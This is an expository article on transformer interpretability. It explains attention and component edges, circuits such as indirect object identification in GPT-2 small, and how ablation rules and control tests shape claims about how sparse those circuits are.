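# Sparse computation paths in transformers: does performance survive when most attention edges are removed?

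## Attention edges, component edges and circuits

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To do this, it must move information between token positions, and a mechanism called attention provides a very large number of connections for doing so. Researchers who cut most of these connections have often found that the model still does a chosen task nearly as well as before. The significance of that finding depends on what counts as a connection, and the literature uses the word "edge" for two quite different things.

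### Inside a transformer

Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. A stack of layers then works on these vectors, and each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms one position's vector at a time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the whole arrangement as a communication channel. Every position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each attention head and MLP reads from the stream and adds its output back into it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which leaves out a rescaling step, layer ℓ does this to the stream h:

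h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

The stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything that earlier components have added. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logits determine the next-token probabilities.

An MLP cannot fetch anything from another position. Only attention does that, and it does it through heads that work in parallel. At every position a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the head computes

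softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of a key vector. The product QKᵀ holds one score for each pair of tokens, the dot product of one token's query with another's key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a reasonable range. The softmax then exponentiates the scores in each row and divides by their total, which leaves a row of positive weights that sum to one. Multiplying by V gives each position a weighted average of the values, and a last matrix writes this average into that position's residual stream.

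An attention edge is a connection in one head through which one token position (the query) reads from another (the key). A model that predicts the next token must not look ahead, so it sets the weight on all later positions to zero. The first token can then read only from itself, the second from two positions and the third from three, so n tokens give 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n+1)/2 edges per head. A sentence of 14 tokens has 105 edges per head, or 15,120 across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers often study. At 512 tokens, a single head has 131,328. An ordinary softmax gives none of these edges a weight of exactly zero, so a little information can always pass through an edge unless it is explicitly removed, as Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*.

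### Edges between components

The other kind of edge, a component edge, connects the output of one component to the input of a later head or MLP, regardless of which token reads from which. Because the residual stream is a sum, the input to a head in layer 9 splits into separate terms, one for each component that wrote to the stream before it, and each term corresponds to one edge. A component edge can skip layers because a component's output stays in the stream for all later components to read.

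Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count about 32,000 component edges in GPT-2 small. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, describes the graph behind such a count. Its 158 nodes are 144 heads, 12 MLPs, the token input and the logits, and each head's query, key and value are separate inputs. This graph has 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the logits, for a total of 32,491. Unlike the number of attention edges, this total does not depend on the text's length, unless a researcher gives every token position its own copy of the graph.

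### One sentence, described twice

In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small does it. In their account, the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. This involves 26 attention heads in seven groups, and three of those groups perform the main steps.

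| Heads | Attention edge | Component edge |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token Heads | the second "John" reads from the first "John" | output enters the value input of the S-Inhibition Heads |
| S-Inhibition Heads | the final "to" reads from the second "John" | output enters the query input of the Name Mover Heads |
| Name Mover Heads | the final "to" reads from "Mary" | output enters the logits |

Both columns describe the same computation, but removing an edge in one column does not remove an edge in the other. For example, overwriting what the S-Inhibition Heads send to the Name Mover Heads' queries leaves every attention edge in place. Wang and colleagues found that the Name Mover Heads then put more of their attention on the first "John" and less on "Mary", because the overwritten signal had steered them away from the repeated name. Conversely, cutting the attention edge from "to" to "Mary"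 in a Name Mover Head leaves every component edge in place but changes what one of them carries.

A path is a chain of edges across layers. For example, the information that "John" occurs twice moves from the first "John" to the second inside a Duplicate Token Head, along a component edge to an S-Inhibition Head, across to "to" inside that head, and then into a Name Mover Head's query. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, write paths as lists of components, such as (MLP 10, MLP 11, logits), and leave out the tokens. Elhage and colleagues distinguish paths into a head's value input, which change what the head moves, from paths into its query or key, which change where it reads. The last step in the "John" example enters the query, so no count of the information moved along attention edges would show it.

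### Large weights and small effects

Attention weights alone don't show which edges are important. In the attention formula, each edge contributes its weight multiplied by a value vector, so an edge with a large weight contributes very little if its value vector is tiny.

Many heads put much of their attention on an attention sink, a token, usually the first, that contributes little to the output. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a 2026 survey, treats that mismatch as the defining property. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that, across five open models from three families, the value vector at the sink is typically only 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as an ordinary value vector in the same head. Models that process images also have sinks among the image patches. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that, in models where every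 layer can attend to the whole input, these sinks took 29 to 77 percent of the attention within the image but supplied 3 to 16 percent of the size of the head's output. The exception was Gemma-4, where some layers can attend only to a limited window of text. Its image sinks have values of ordinary size and do matter. So one can't safely dismiss a heavily attended token as a sink without looking at its values.

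Even a large contribution to the residual stream may have no effect on the output, because downstream components may not read the part it lands in or another head may cancel it. It may also push the prediction in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that attend to "Mary" just as the Name Mover Heads do but lower its score. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the older dispute over whether attention shows which tokens matter, including a 2019 study by Serrano and Smith in which removing highly attended tokens often made little difference, while removing barely attended ones sometimes ruined the prediction. One therefore has to remove an edge to learn whether it matters.

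### The tasks

Most of the experiments use small tasks with a clear right answer, and besides IOI three of them come up again and again.

In the greater-than task, the prompt is an unfinished sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the model should favour two-digit endings above 32. Hanna and colleagues measure success as the total probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones.

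Induction is the copying of a pattern from earlier in the text, so that after A B … A the model predicts B. In an example from Conmy and colleagues, the model should complete "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". Induction heads do this by attending to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that they also play a large part in how models pick up patterns from a prompt in general. The copy task is a stricter version in which the model repeats a long string of letters.

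In the docstring completion task, a model must fill in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. For example, if the function begins `def f(self, a, b, c, d):` and its documentation already lists `:param a:` and `:param b:`, the model should write `c` after the next `:param`.

### Circuits and their scores

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and edges that someone has proposed as responsible for a given behaviour. The proposal may be wrong, and much of the dispute in this field is about how to test it.

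A circuit's size can be measured by its density, the share of candidate edges that it keeps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports this ratio. The figure depends on what counts as a candidate. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit are 18 percent of the heads in GPT-2 small, but Wang and colleagues count pairs of a head and a token position, and by that count the circuit is 1.1 percent of the model. Densities that measure different things can also be similar by coincidence. Conmy and colleagues recovered a circuit for a single task, greater-than, with 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 component edges, about 0.2 percent, and left the model's weights unchanged. Draye and colleagues retrained the same model until it used 0.22 percent of its attention edges on general text.

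Judging whether a circuit works also requires a measure of the behaviour. The usual choice for IOI is the logit difference, the model's score for the correct token minus its score for a wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The logit difference doesn't measure how much probability the model gives to the rest of the vocabulary, and the right name's average probability was only 49 percent.

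Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. The experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit, which means replacing what those parts carry with something uninformative, such as an average or the values from another prompt, and then measures the behaviour again. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) puts the score on a common scale:

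faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the chosen measure averaged over prompts, M is the full model, C is the circuit alone and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the fully ablated model. Not everyone uses this scale. Wang and colleagues compare the logit differences directly and find that their circuit keeps 87 percent of the full model's. Khadka compares the whole distribution over next tokens, which is a stricter test because a circuit could keep the gap between "Mary" and "John" while making both names far less likely than "the".

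The complement test removes the circuit, keeps the rest of the model, and checks whether the behaviour disappears. Hanna and colleagues tested both the circuit alone and its complement on the greater-than task. To silence part of the model, they fed it values from prompts whose start year ended in 01. The circuit alone kept 89.5 percent of the model's performance. With the circuit silenced, the probability difference was −36.6 percent, meaning that the model put more probability on impossible years than on possible ones. Complements fall less far in *Query Circuits* (2025), which reports scores of about 0.1 to 0.2 for them on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Randomly assembled circuits score about the same, so a complement's score is hard to judge without a random baseline.

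### Three claims to keep apart

People who say that a transformer "only needs" a few of its edges may mean any of three things.

They may mean that a few edges suffice for a task. High faithfulness at low density is enough evidence for this.

A claim about a small circuit may mean that the model normally relies on it. Faithfulness is not enough to show this, because other components may compensate when the circuit is removed, as *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits in parallel, either of which can produce the answer. Each circuit alone is perfectly faithful, and removing either one changes nothing. They found some of this redundancy in GPT-2 small, where knocking out all the Name Mover Heads at once reduced the logit difference by only 5 percent because other heads compensated.

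Conversely, a small set of edges can be necessary for a task without being nearly sufficient for it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how four models, from GPT-2 up to models of about four billion parameters, handle the difference between living and non-living things. The sufficient circuits were often large, but ablating only the 20 highest-ranked edges brought faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models. The number of edges a task needs can therefore differ widely depending on whether one measures necessity or sufficiency.

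Or they may mean that a model can be retrained to need only a few. This is a claim about what training can produce, since retraining makes a different model. On one copying prompt, Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads to account for 90 percent of the original GPT-2's preference for the right letter, and 9 heads after retraining. This shows that training can find a compact solution, but not that the original model was already using only those 9 heads.

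## What replaces an edge that is cut

When an edge is cut, the receiving component still adds up its inputs, so the experimenter has to decide what replaces the missing contribution. This choice, called the ablation rule, affects how much damage the cut does and therefore how few edges the model seems to need.

### Two ways to close an attention edge

If a query gives token j the weight a_j and that token's value is v_j, the head's output at the query's position is Σ a_j v_j. The edge from token j contributes the term a_j v_j.

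Score masking removes a token c before the softmax by setting its score to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the token gets no weight. The softmax now divides by a smaller total, and every other weight grows:

a′_j = a_j / (1 − a_c)

*AtMan* (2023) notes that setting an attention score to 0 would not remove the edge. The exponential of 0 is 1, so the token would keep some of the attention weight.

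The alternative is to compute the softmax as usual and then set a_c to zero. The other weights stay the same, so they sum to less than one. The output loses exactly a_c v_c, so this is zero ablation of the attention edge. Setting v_c to zero removes the same term for every query that attends to the token.

Suppose a query gives weight 0.6 to an attention sink with value 0, weight 0.3 to a name with value 10, and weight 0.1 to another token with value 2. (Real values are vectors, but single numbers are enough here.) The output is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.2. Masking the sink's score before the softmax raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25, which raises the output to 8.0. The output stays at 3.2 if the sink's weight is instead set to zero after the softmax, because the sink's value is 0 and the other weights don't change.

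Masking changes the output by a_c(v̄ − v_c), where v̄ is the weighted average of the remaining values. For the sink, that is 0.6 × (8 − 0) = 4.8. Masking is therefore harmless only when the token's value is close to the average of the others, whereas zeroing is harmless when the value is close to zero. The difference can be large in heads that use a sink. If a head puts 95 percent of its attention on the sink, masking the sink multiplies the weights on all other tokens by 20.

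Masking is the right way to test how a head would behave if it couldn't see a token, while zeroing is better for measuring how much the token was contributing. Geva and colleagues introduced masking in 2023 as "attention knockout", a way to stop attention from moving information out of chosen tokens. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) describes a variant that knocks out attention to every token except the first and the current one, to keep the model in a reasonable operating range. If a head uses the first token as a sink, the weight taken from the other tokens can shift there harmlessly.

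### Putting something else in its place

A component edge has no softmax of its own, so score masking doesn't apply to it. The experimenter instead swaps individual terms in the sum that the receiving component, or reader, takes from the residual stream. If z is 1 for an edge that stays and 0 for an edge that goes, the input to reader r is

x_r = Σ_w [z_wr a_w + (1 − z_wr) b_w]

where a_w is now the contribution of writer w and b_w is its replacement. The ablation rules differ only in b_w:

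- Zero ablation uses b_w = 0.
- Mean ablation uses the average of a_w over a dataset.
- Interchange ablation uses ã_w, the contribution of the same writer on a matched prompt with a different answer.
- Optimal ablation uses a constant a*, chosen to do as little damage as possible.

Resample ablation, a relative of interchange, takes the contribution from another prompt drawn at random from the dataset. Some researchers use the two names as synonyms.

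All of these replacements also work on attention edges if each position plays the same role in every prompt. Templates such as the IOI sentences meet this condition, so Wang and colleagues could compute a separate mean for each token position. In ordinary text, the fourth token may be a verb in one sentence and a comma in the next, so a mean for that position has little meaning. Masking and zeroing need no second prompt or dataset, so they are easier to use on arbitrary text.

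In the earlier example, the edge from the name carries 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. We can compare the rules by cutting this edge. If the dataset contains two equally common names, with values 10 and 4, and the weights are the same for both, the edge carries 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 with the second name and 2.1 on average.

| Rule | Edges it applies to | Output with the name edge cut | What the experimenter learns |
|---|---|---|---|
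| Score masking | attention | 0.29 | how the head behaves when it cannot see the name |
| Zero ablation | both | 0.2 | what happens when the contribution vanishes |
| Mean ablation | both | 2.3 | whether it matters how this prompt differs from the average one |
| Interchange ablation | both | 1.4 | whether it matters how this prompt differs from its partner |
| Optimal ablation | both | 3.1 | how well the model can do with no information from this edge |

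The last output depends on how the rest of the model uses the head. For example, a later unit might compute max(0, output − 3), and a good replacement would keep this unit's squared error small. The unit normally gives 0.2 for the first name and 0 for the second. With a constant, it gives the same value for both names, and the best compromise is 0.1. That requires an output of 3.1, and so a constant of 2.9, and the average squared error is 0.01. Mean ablation gives an output of 2.3, so the unit stays at 0 for both names and the error is 0.02. If the later unit passed the output on unchanged, the best constant would be the mean.

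### Lost information and false information

In this example, mean ablation hides the name and also makes the later unit respond to every prompt as if it contained the second name. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the second effect spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the information the component carried about the prompt. A replacement value can spoof by making one input look like another, or by conflicting with information in the intact parts of the model, which may produce a combination that never arose in training. Only the effect of deletion shows how much the model needed the information, but an ordinary ablation measures both effects together.

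Their remedy is to find the replacement with the least spoofing. For a component A, they choose

a* = argmin_a E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))]

where M(X) is the full model's prediction on a prompt X, M_A(X, a) is its prediction when A has the value a, and L measures the difference between the two. No rule whose replacement is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average. The proof is short. A random replacement that is independent of the prompt amounts to a lottery over constants, so its expected loss is an average of the losses of those constants, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. Zero, mean and resample ablation all fall under this result. Any damage that they do beyond the optimal constant must be spoofing, because the constant gives away nothing about the individual prompt either.

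By this measure, most of the damage found under the older rules is spoofing. Li and Janson ablated the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time on IOI. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. Interchange came much closer. Optimal ablation did 89 percent as much damage as interchange, and the two ranked the components in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.59 for zero ablation). But the replacement used in interchange still depends on the prompt, since the matched prompt shares most of its words. Interchange may therefore leave useful information in place, and the proof doesn't cover it.

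The gaps are also wide for whole circuits. With 1,000 component edges kept, the best IOI circuit under optimal ablation had 32 percent lower loss than the best one under interchange, 62 percent lower than under mean ablation and 88 percent lower than under resampling. Li and Janson also compared circuits that researchers had found by hand with circuits from an automatic search. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size improved on the hand-made ones by 29 percent on IOI and 42 percent on greater-than. Under the other rules, the search found circuits with fewer edges and 70 to 85 percent lower loss than the hand-made ones. Li and Janson take this as a sign that the older rules underrated the hand-made circuits. This is reasonable, but it assumes that they contain the important parts.

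Optimal ablation requires training to find each constant. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts each constant at the dataset mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. The best constants also depend on which other edges are missing, so refitting them for every candidate is impractical in a search that tests thousands of circuits one after another. And because a* is defined only as the constant that does the least damage, it may be far from the values that a component normally produces.

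### States the model never produces

Distribution shift, where an intervention produces activations that the model doesn't produce on ordinary inputs, can occur even when every replacement comes from a real prompt. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a simple geometric proof. Imagine a layer whose state is a pair of numbers, and suppose that for inputs of one class the state always lies within a distance r of a centre c. Take two such states, c + u and c + v, and build a new one with the first number of one and the second number of the other. Its distance from the centre is

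√(u₁² + v₂²)

If u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), both original states are within the permitted region. The new state combines an ordinary half from each, but its distance from the origin is r√2, about 41 percent too far.

Grant and colleagues extend the result to every shape the region of normal states could have, except a box with sides parallel to the axes. Only in such a box can each coordinate vary independently. With any other shape, patching enough pairs of states will eventually produce a state outside the region. Cutting component edges by interchange carries the same risk, because the receiving component gets a sum in which some terms come from one prompt and some from another. Grant and colleagues also tested three common kinds of intervention on real models and found that patched states were farther from natural states than natural states were from each other. None of these interventions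 was an edge cut, so the measurements don't show how far a typical circuit test moves states from natural ones.

Leaving the region may not matter, depending on what the experimenter wants to conclude. If the next step multiplies the state h by a matrix W, a shift δ with Wδ = 0 has no effect, because W(h + δ) = Wh. More generally, if the computation downstream of the cut produces the same output despite the shift, for all the inputs in question, the shift doesn't undermine a claim about the output. It may still undermine a claim about an intermediate layer, where it could change the computation before a later layer cancels it.

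A shift in activations is most dangerous when it produces the expected answer through a mechanism that natural inputs don't trigger. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that assigns an input to class A when the sum of three units is positive. The third unit is always inactive on natural inputs. They then add the average difference between the classes to two inputs from class B, a common way to test whether a direction in the network encodes the class. The network switches to A, as the hypothesis predicts. For one of the two inputs, however, the third unit alone causes the switch, so the experiment appears to confirm a mechanism that the network never uses.

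A shift can also change the output in only some contexts. In an extended version of the same network, the patched input still gives class A in some contexts, but in others it gives a third class, C, which no natural input would produce there. An experimenter who tested only the first set of contexts would not notice the problem.

### A measured case of renormalisation

A rule for replacing cut edges can disturb a layer more than another rule does but the final output less. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, found this in a version of π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its input begins with a fixed start token that behaves like an attention sink. In layer 1, the tokens that represent the robot's actions give the start token 78 percent of their attention, and the start token's value vector has a length of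 0.73, against a median of 12.50 for image tokens.

Zheng and colleagues either masked the start token's score or zeroed its value. If B is what the start token adds to the layer's output, and C is what the other tokens add when they take over its weight through renormalisation, then zeroing changes the output by −B and masking changes it by C − B. Masking would have no effect if C equalled B, but the average change was 5.67 under masking and 2.96 under zeroing, so renormalisation nearly doubled the change in the layer's output. These averages exclude queries with almost all of their attention on the start token, including about half the queries in layer 1, because the calculation becomes unstable for them.

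Masking changed the robot's planned actions less than zeroing did, even though it caused the larger local change. Across 15 starting states, the median deviation from the unedited plan was 0.036 under masking and 0.238 under zeroing. Zheng and colleagues leave the reason open. The local change from masking may fall mostly where later layers don't respond to it. That would fit Grant and colleagues' account of harmless divergence, but nobody has tested this explanation.

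A third intervention replaced the token's value with its value from a different observation. The median deviation was only 0.003. In 250 simulated attempts at household tasks, the robot succeeded 107 times without edits, 107 times with the replaced value, 116 times with the token masked and 140 times with its value zeroed. In a second run, zeroing raised the count from 114 to 129. The start token evidently supplies something close to a constant. Its edges would appear irrelevant in an interchange test, because the constant is the same in both inputs. Zero ablation shows that the constant does affect behaviour, in this case for the worse.

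### How the rule changes the size of a circuit

The same disagreement appears when researchers count edges. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. ACDC is an automatic search that discards an edge between components if it has little effect on the output. They kept the threshold for discarding an edge fixed and changed only the ablation rule.

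| Replacement for cut edges | Average edges kept | Density (share of component edges) | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 353 | 1.09% | 90.75% |
| Zero | 2,195 | 6.76% | 87.50% |

Under zero ablation, the search kept six times as many edges and still produced a slightly less accurate circuit. A different threshold might narrow the gap, because the same threshold may not be equally strict under both ablation rules. But a claim that IOI needs about 1 percent of GPT-2's component edges holds only for a particular way of cutting the other 99 percent.

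One reason for the gap is visible in the formula for the reader's input. With ã_w as the replacement, it can be rearranged as

x_r = Σ_w ã_w + Σ_w z_wr (a_w − ã_w)

The first sum is the full input that the reader would receive on the matched prompt. The second adds, for each kept edge, the difference between its values on the two prompts. A circuit with no edges is therefore the whole model running normally on the matched prompt.

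Suppose the IOI prompt about Mary and John is paired with one that uses the names Gary, Nora and Naomi instead. Both prompts have the same grammar and word order, and both call for a name at the end. Under interchange, the cut edges still carry this shared information, so the circuit only has to carry what differs, namely who was mentioned and who was mentioned twice. Interchange can therefore overstate what the kept edges do on their own, because the supposedly removed edges still contribute to the measured performance. Zero ablation removes the shared information too, so the circuit has to rebuild it and also work with inputs that may be far from normal. The comparison by Chen and colleagues doesn't separate these two difficulties.

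Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, isolate the effect of information shared across prompts in a tiny transformer whose algorithm they know exactly, because a compiler generated its weights from a program. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The only useful information that one edge between components carries to an attention head is the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's contents with those from another prompt changes nothing, and the edge isn't part of the circuit under this rule. Zeroing the edge removes the positions, so it is part of the circuit under zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues had tested three search methods that used or approximated the replacement rule, but had compared the results with the circuit that is correct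 under zero ablation, which none of the methods fully recovered. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that is correct under replacement, and had all three methods score edges rather than whole components, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

They conclude that the ablation rule is part of the definition of the task. Zero ablation is appropriate if the IOI circuit should include whatever makes GPT-2 produce a name at all. If the question is only how the model picks the right name, they favor mean ablation because, like interchange, it preserves whatever is constant across the prompts. On this view, the 353-edge circuit is a legitimate answer to the narrower question.

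Interchange can also make the task harder for the circuit, because the cut edges carry evidence for the partner's names that the circuit has to overcome. Li and Janson call this spoofing. In other cases, the replacement removes parts of the model that pushed it towards a wrong answer. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) uses this to explain why some circuits separate the right answer from the wrong one more sharply than the full model does. That study retrained models to perform a task through fewer component edges, and its circuits for subject-verb agreement had a median accuracy of 77.7 percent, against 76.4 percent for the original models.

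Senthil Kumar chose interchange because zeroing an edge would mix up the edge's importance with the effect of an unfamiliar input. But the circuits' scores depend heavily on that choice. When mean ablation replaced interchange, docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Retraining is not the obvious cause, since circuits from models with unchanged weights were similarly fragile when they cut a comparable share of edges. Circuits that survived a change of replacement rule generally kept most of the graph. Mean ablation may score lower because an average over many prompts blurs details that a matched docstring prompt shares with the original, or because the average is itself an unnatural input, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

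Less obvious choices can also change a circuit's score. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then rescored the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues, whose original score was 87 percent. Replacing activations with ones sampled from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with an average over prompts, and averaging over more prompts gave higher scores. Cutting individual edges gave higher scores than replacing the whole output of each head. When they cut edges only at the token positions that the circuit specifies, which is the closest match to what Wang and colleagues had proposed, the median score was well above 100 percent. Under any one procedure, scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt, so an average near 100 percent can include prompts on which the circuit does far worse than the full model and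 others on which it scores above 100 percent.

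## Telling lost information from disturbed activations

The result of a single cut is ambiguous. If performance falls, the edge may have carried information that the model needed, or the cut may have put later layers into states in which they don't work properly. If performance holds, the edge may be unused, or another part of the model may have compensated. Choosing the replacement carefully makes a misleading fall less likely but still possible, so researchers also run controls, each of which rules out only some of the explanations.

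### Cutting the same number of edges elsewhere

The simplest control is to cut the same number of other edges. If cutting those does as much damage, the edges under study are not special.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* applies this control to the 20 edges whose removal destroyed the preference for living or non-living nouns. The prompts come in pairs, such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which should continue with a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which should continue with something like a storm. Each cut is an interchange ablation between the two prompts in a pair. The experimenters ranked all component edges by their estimated effect, using a gradient-based method. They then cut the top 20, each successive block of 20 from rank 21 to 200, and 100 random sets of 20 from the same range.

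| Model | Faithfulness with the top 20 cut | Most damaging block from ranks 21–200 | Most damaging random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 0.760 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 0.749 |

No alternative set came close to causing the same collapse, so removing 20 important edges does not always cause it. But sets with the same number of edges can disturb the model by different amounts. Edges are ranked by how much their content changes between the two prompts, multiplied by how sensitive the output is to that change. Edges with large changes therefore tend to rank high, and removing the top 20 may disturb the model more than removing the other sets does. Position also matters, because the connection from the token input to the first MLP was among the most important in these models, and a change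 there can reach every later layer. A stricter control would use comparison sets that change the inputs of later components by a similar amount.

### Measuring the size of a cut

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a scale for this. They gave four language models factual statements to judge as true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. Suppose that a neuron has the value a on a statement and a′ on its partner. With midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and contrast Δ = a′ − a, replacing the neuron's value with v gives the dose

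λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement, as interchange ablation does. Doses outside this range push the activation beyond the range between those two values.

For example, suppose a neuron has the value 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Zeroing it on the true statement gives a dose of 2(4 − 0)/(−2) = −4, far beyond the partner's value. On the false statement, Δ changes sign and the dose is +4, so zeroing exaggerates the signal it was supposed to remove. If the two values were 5 and 4, the doses would be −9 and +9. Zeroing one neuron is therefore a very different intervention for different pairs of prompts. Mean ablation is neutral on average, but it also gives a large dose to individual pairs with a small contrast. Two experiments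 that each cut 20 edges can differ in the same way.

### Cutting other edges in the same layers

A more specific control keeps the layers and the method of cutting fixed and changes only which tokens can read from which. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) uses this control on Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a short name and a one-sentence description. A marker token in front of the option gathers information about it, and the model computes the option's score from that token.

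Khan and colleagues tested whether their fine-tuned version of Laya follows names or descriptions by moving every name onto another option's description. The correct answer was still the option with the correct description, but the model followed the misplaced name on 66.9 percent of 320 questions. This rate fell to 16.2 percent when they used score masking to block the edges from each marker to its own option's name in every head of layers 14 to 17 out of 28.

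The table gives results for the 160 questions from two subject areas not used to choose the layers. The last column covers all 320 questions with the names in their proper places.

| Edges blocked in layers 14–17 | Follows the misplaced name | Correct with original names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Marker to own name | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Marker to own description | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| Marker to the text | 76.2% | 90.3% |
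| Marker to the question | 75.0% | 90.9% |
| Marker to other options | 71.9% | 90.3% |
| Name to own description | 76.9% | 89.7% |

General disruption of these layers can't explain this pattern. Blocking most kinds of edge had little effect, and blocking the description edges pushed the rate in the opposite direction, as expected if names and descriptions compete. In the middle layers, an average of 27 percent of the markers' attention went to the question, while only about 12 percent went to the name even in the six layers where it got most. Masking the question therefore probably made the remaining weights grow more than masking the name did, yet it changed nothing. However, the disturbance also depends on the value vectors.

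Accuracy with the original names is a further check, because a badly damaged model would fail there too. The check is lenient here, since the name and the description point to the same option and the model needs only one of them. It still revealed a problem when Khan and colleagues ablated whole heads. Removing the 80 heads that most favoured the name reduced the shortcut rate from 75.0 to 29.4 percent, but accuracy with the original names fell to 41.9 percent. When 80 random heads were removed, that accuracy was still 85.2 percent. The top heads evidently do much more than read names, so the lower shortcut rate is weak evidence about names in particular.

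The controls don't show that the model's states stayed normal. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions created activations that did not occur in training, and that another kind of ablation might shift the boundaries by a layer or two. They did get a similar result with a different intervention, patching. Copying the markers' states from a run with the original names into a run with the swapped names restored at most 4 percent of the lost margin at layer 12, and 70 to 90 percent at layer 16. Patching can also disturb a model, but it is unlikely to produce the same boundary by accident.

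### Removing the circuit and keeping the rest

The complement test can reveal parallel routes, because a behaviour that survives without the proposed circuit must come from elsewhere in the model. If the behaviour disappears, the cause could still be disturbed activations rather than lost information.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this test and two others into formal statistical tests:

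- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each beat the other on about half of the prompts. The tolerance was 10 percentage points either way.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining model should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the experimenter has added to it.

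They tried the tests on six known circuits. Two of these came from compiled transformers, whose correct circuits are known.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring completion | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The failures are more informative than the passes, because a circuit passes the equivalence or independence test if the test detects no discrepancy, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss a real one. The IOI circuit failed the independence test, which means that the rest of GPT-2 small still had information about the task. The circuits were also larger than necessary, since removing about 20 percent of the edges in the IOI circuit or half of those in the greater-than circuit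 had little effect on faithfulness.

Still, these circuits are far from arbitrary. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges. For all four circuits found in trained models, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model.

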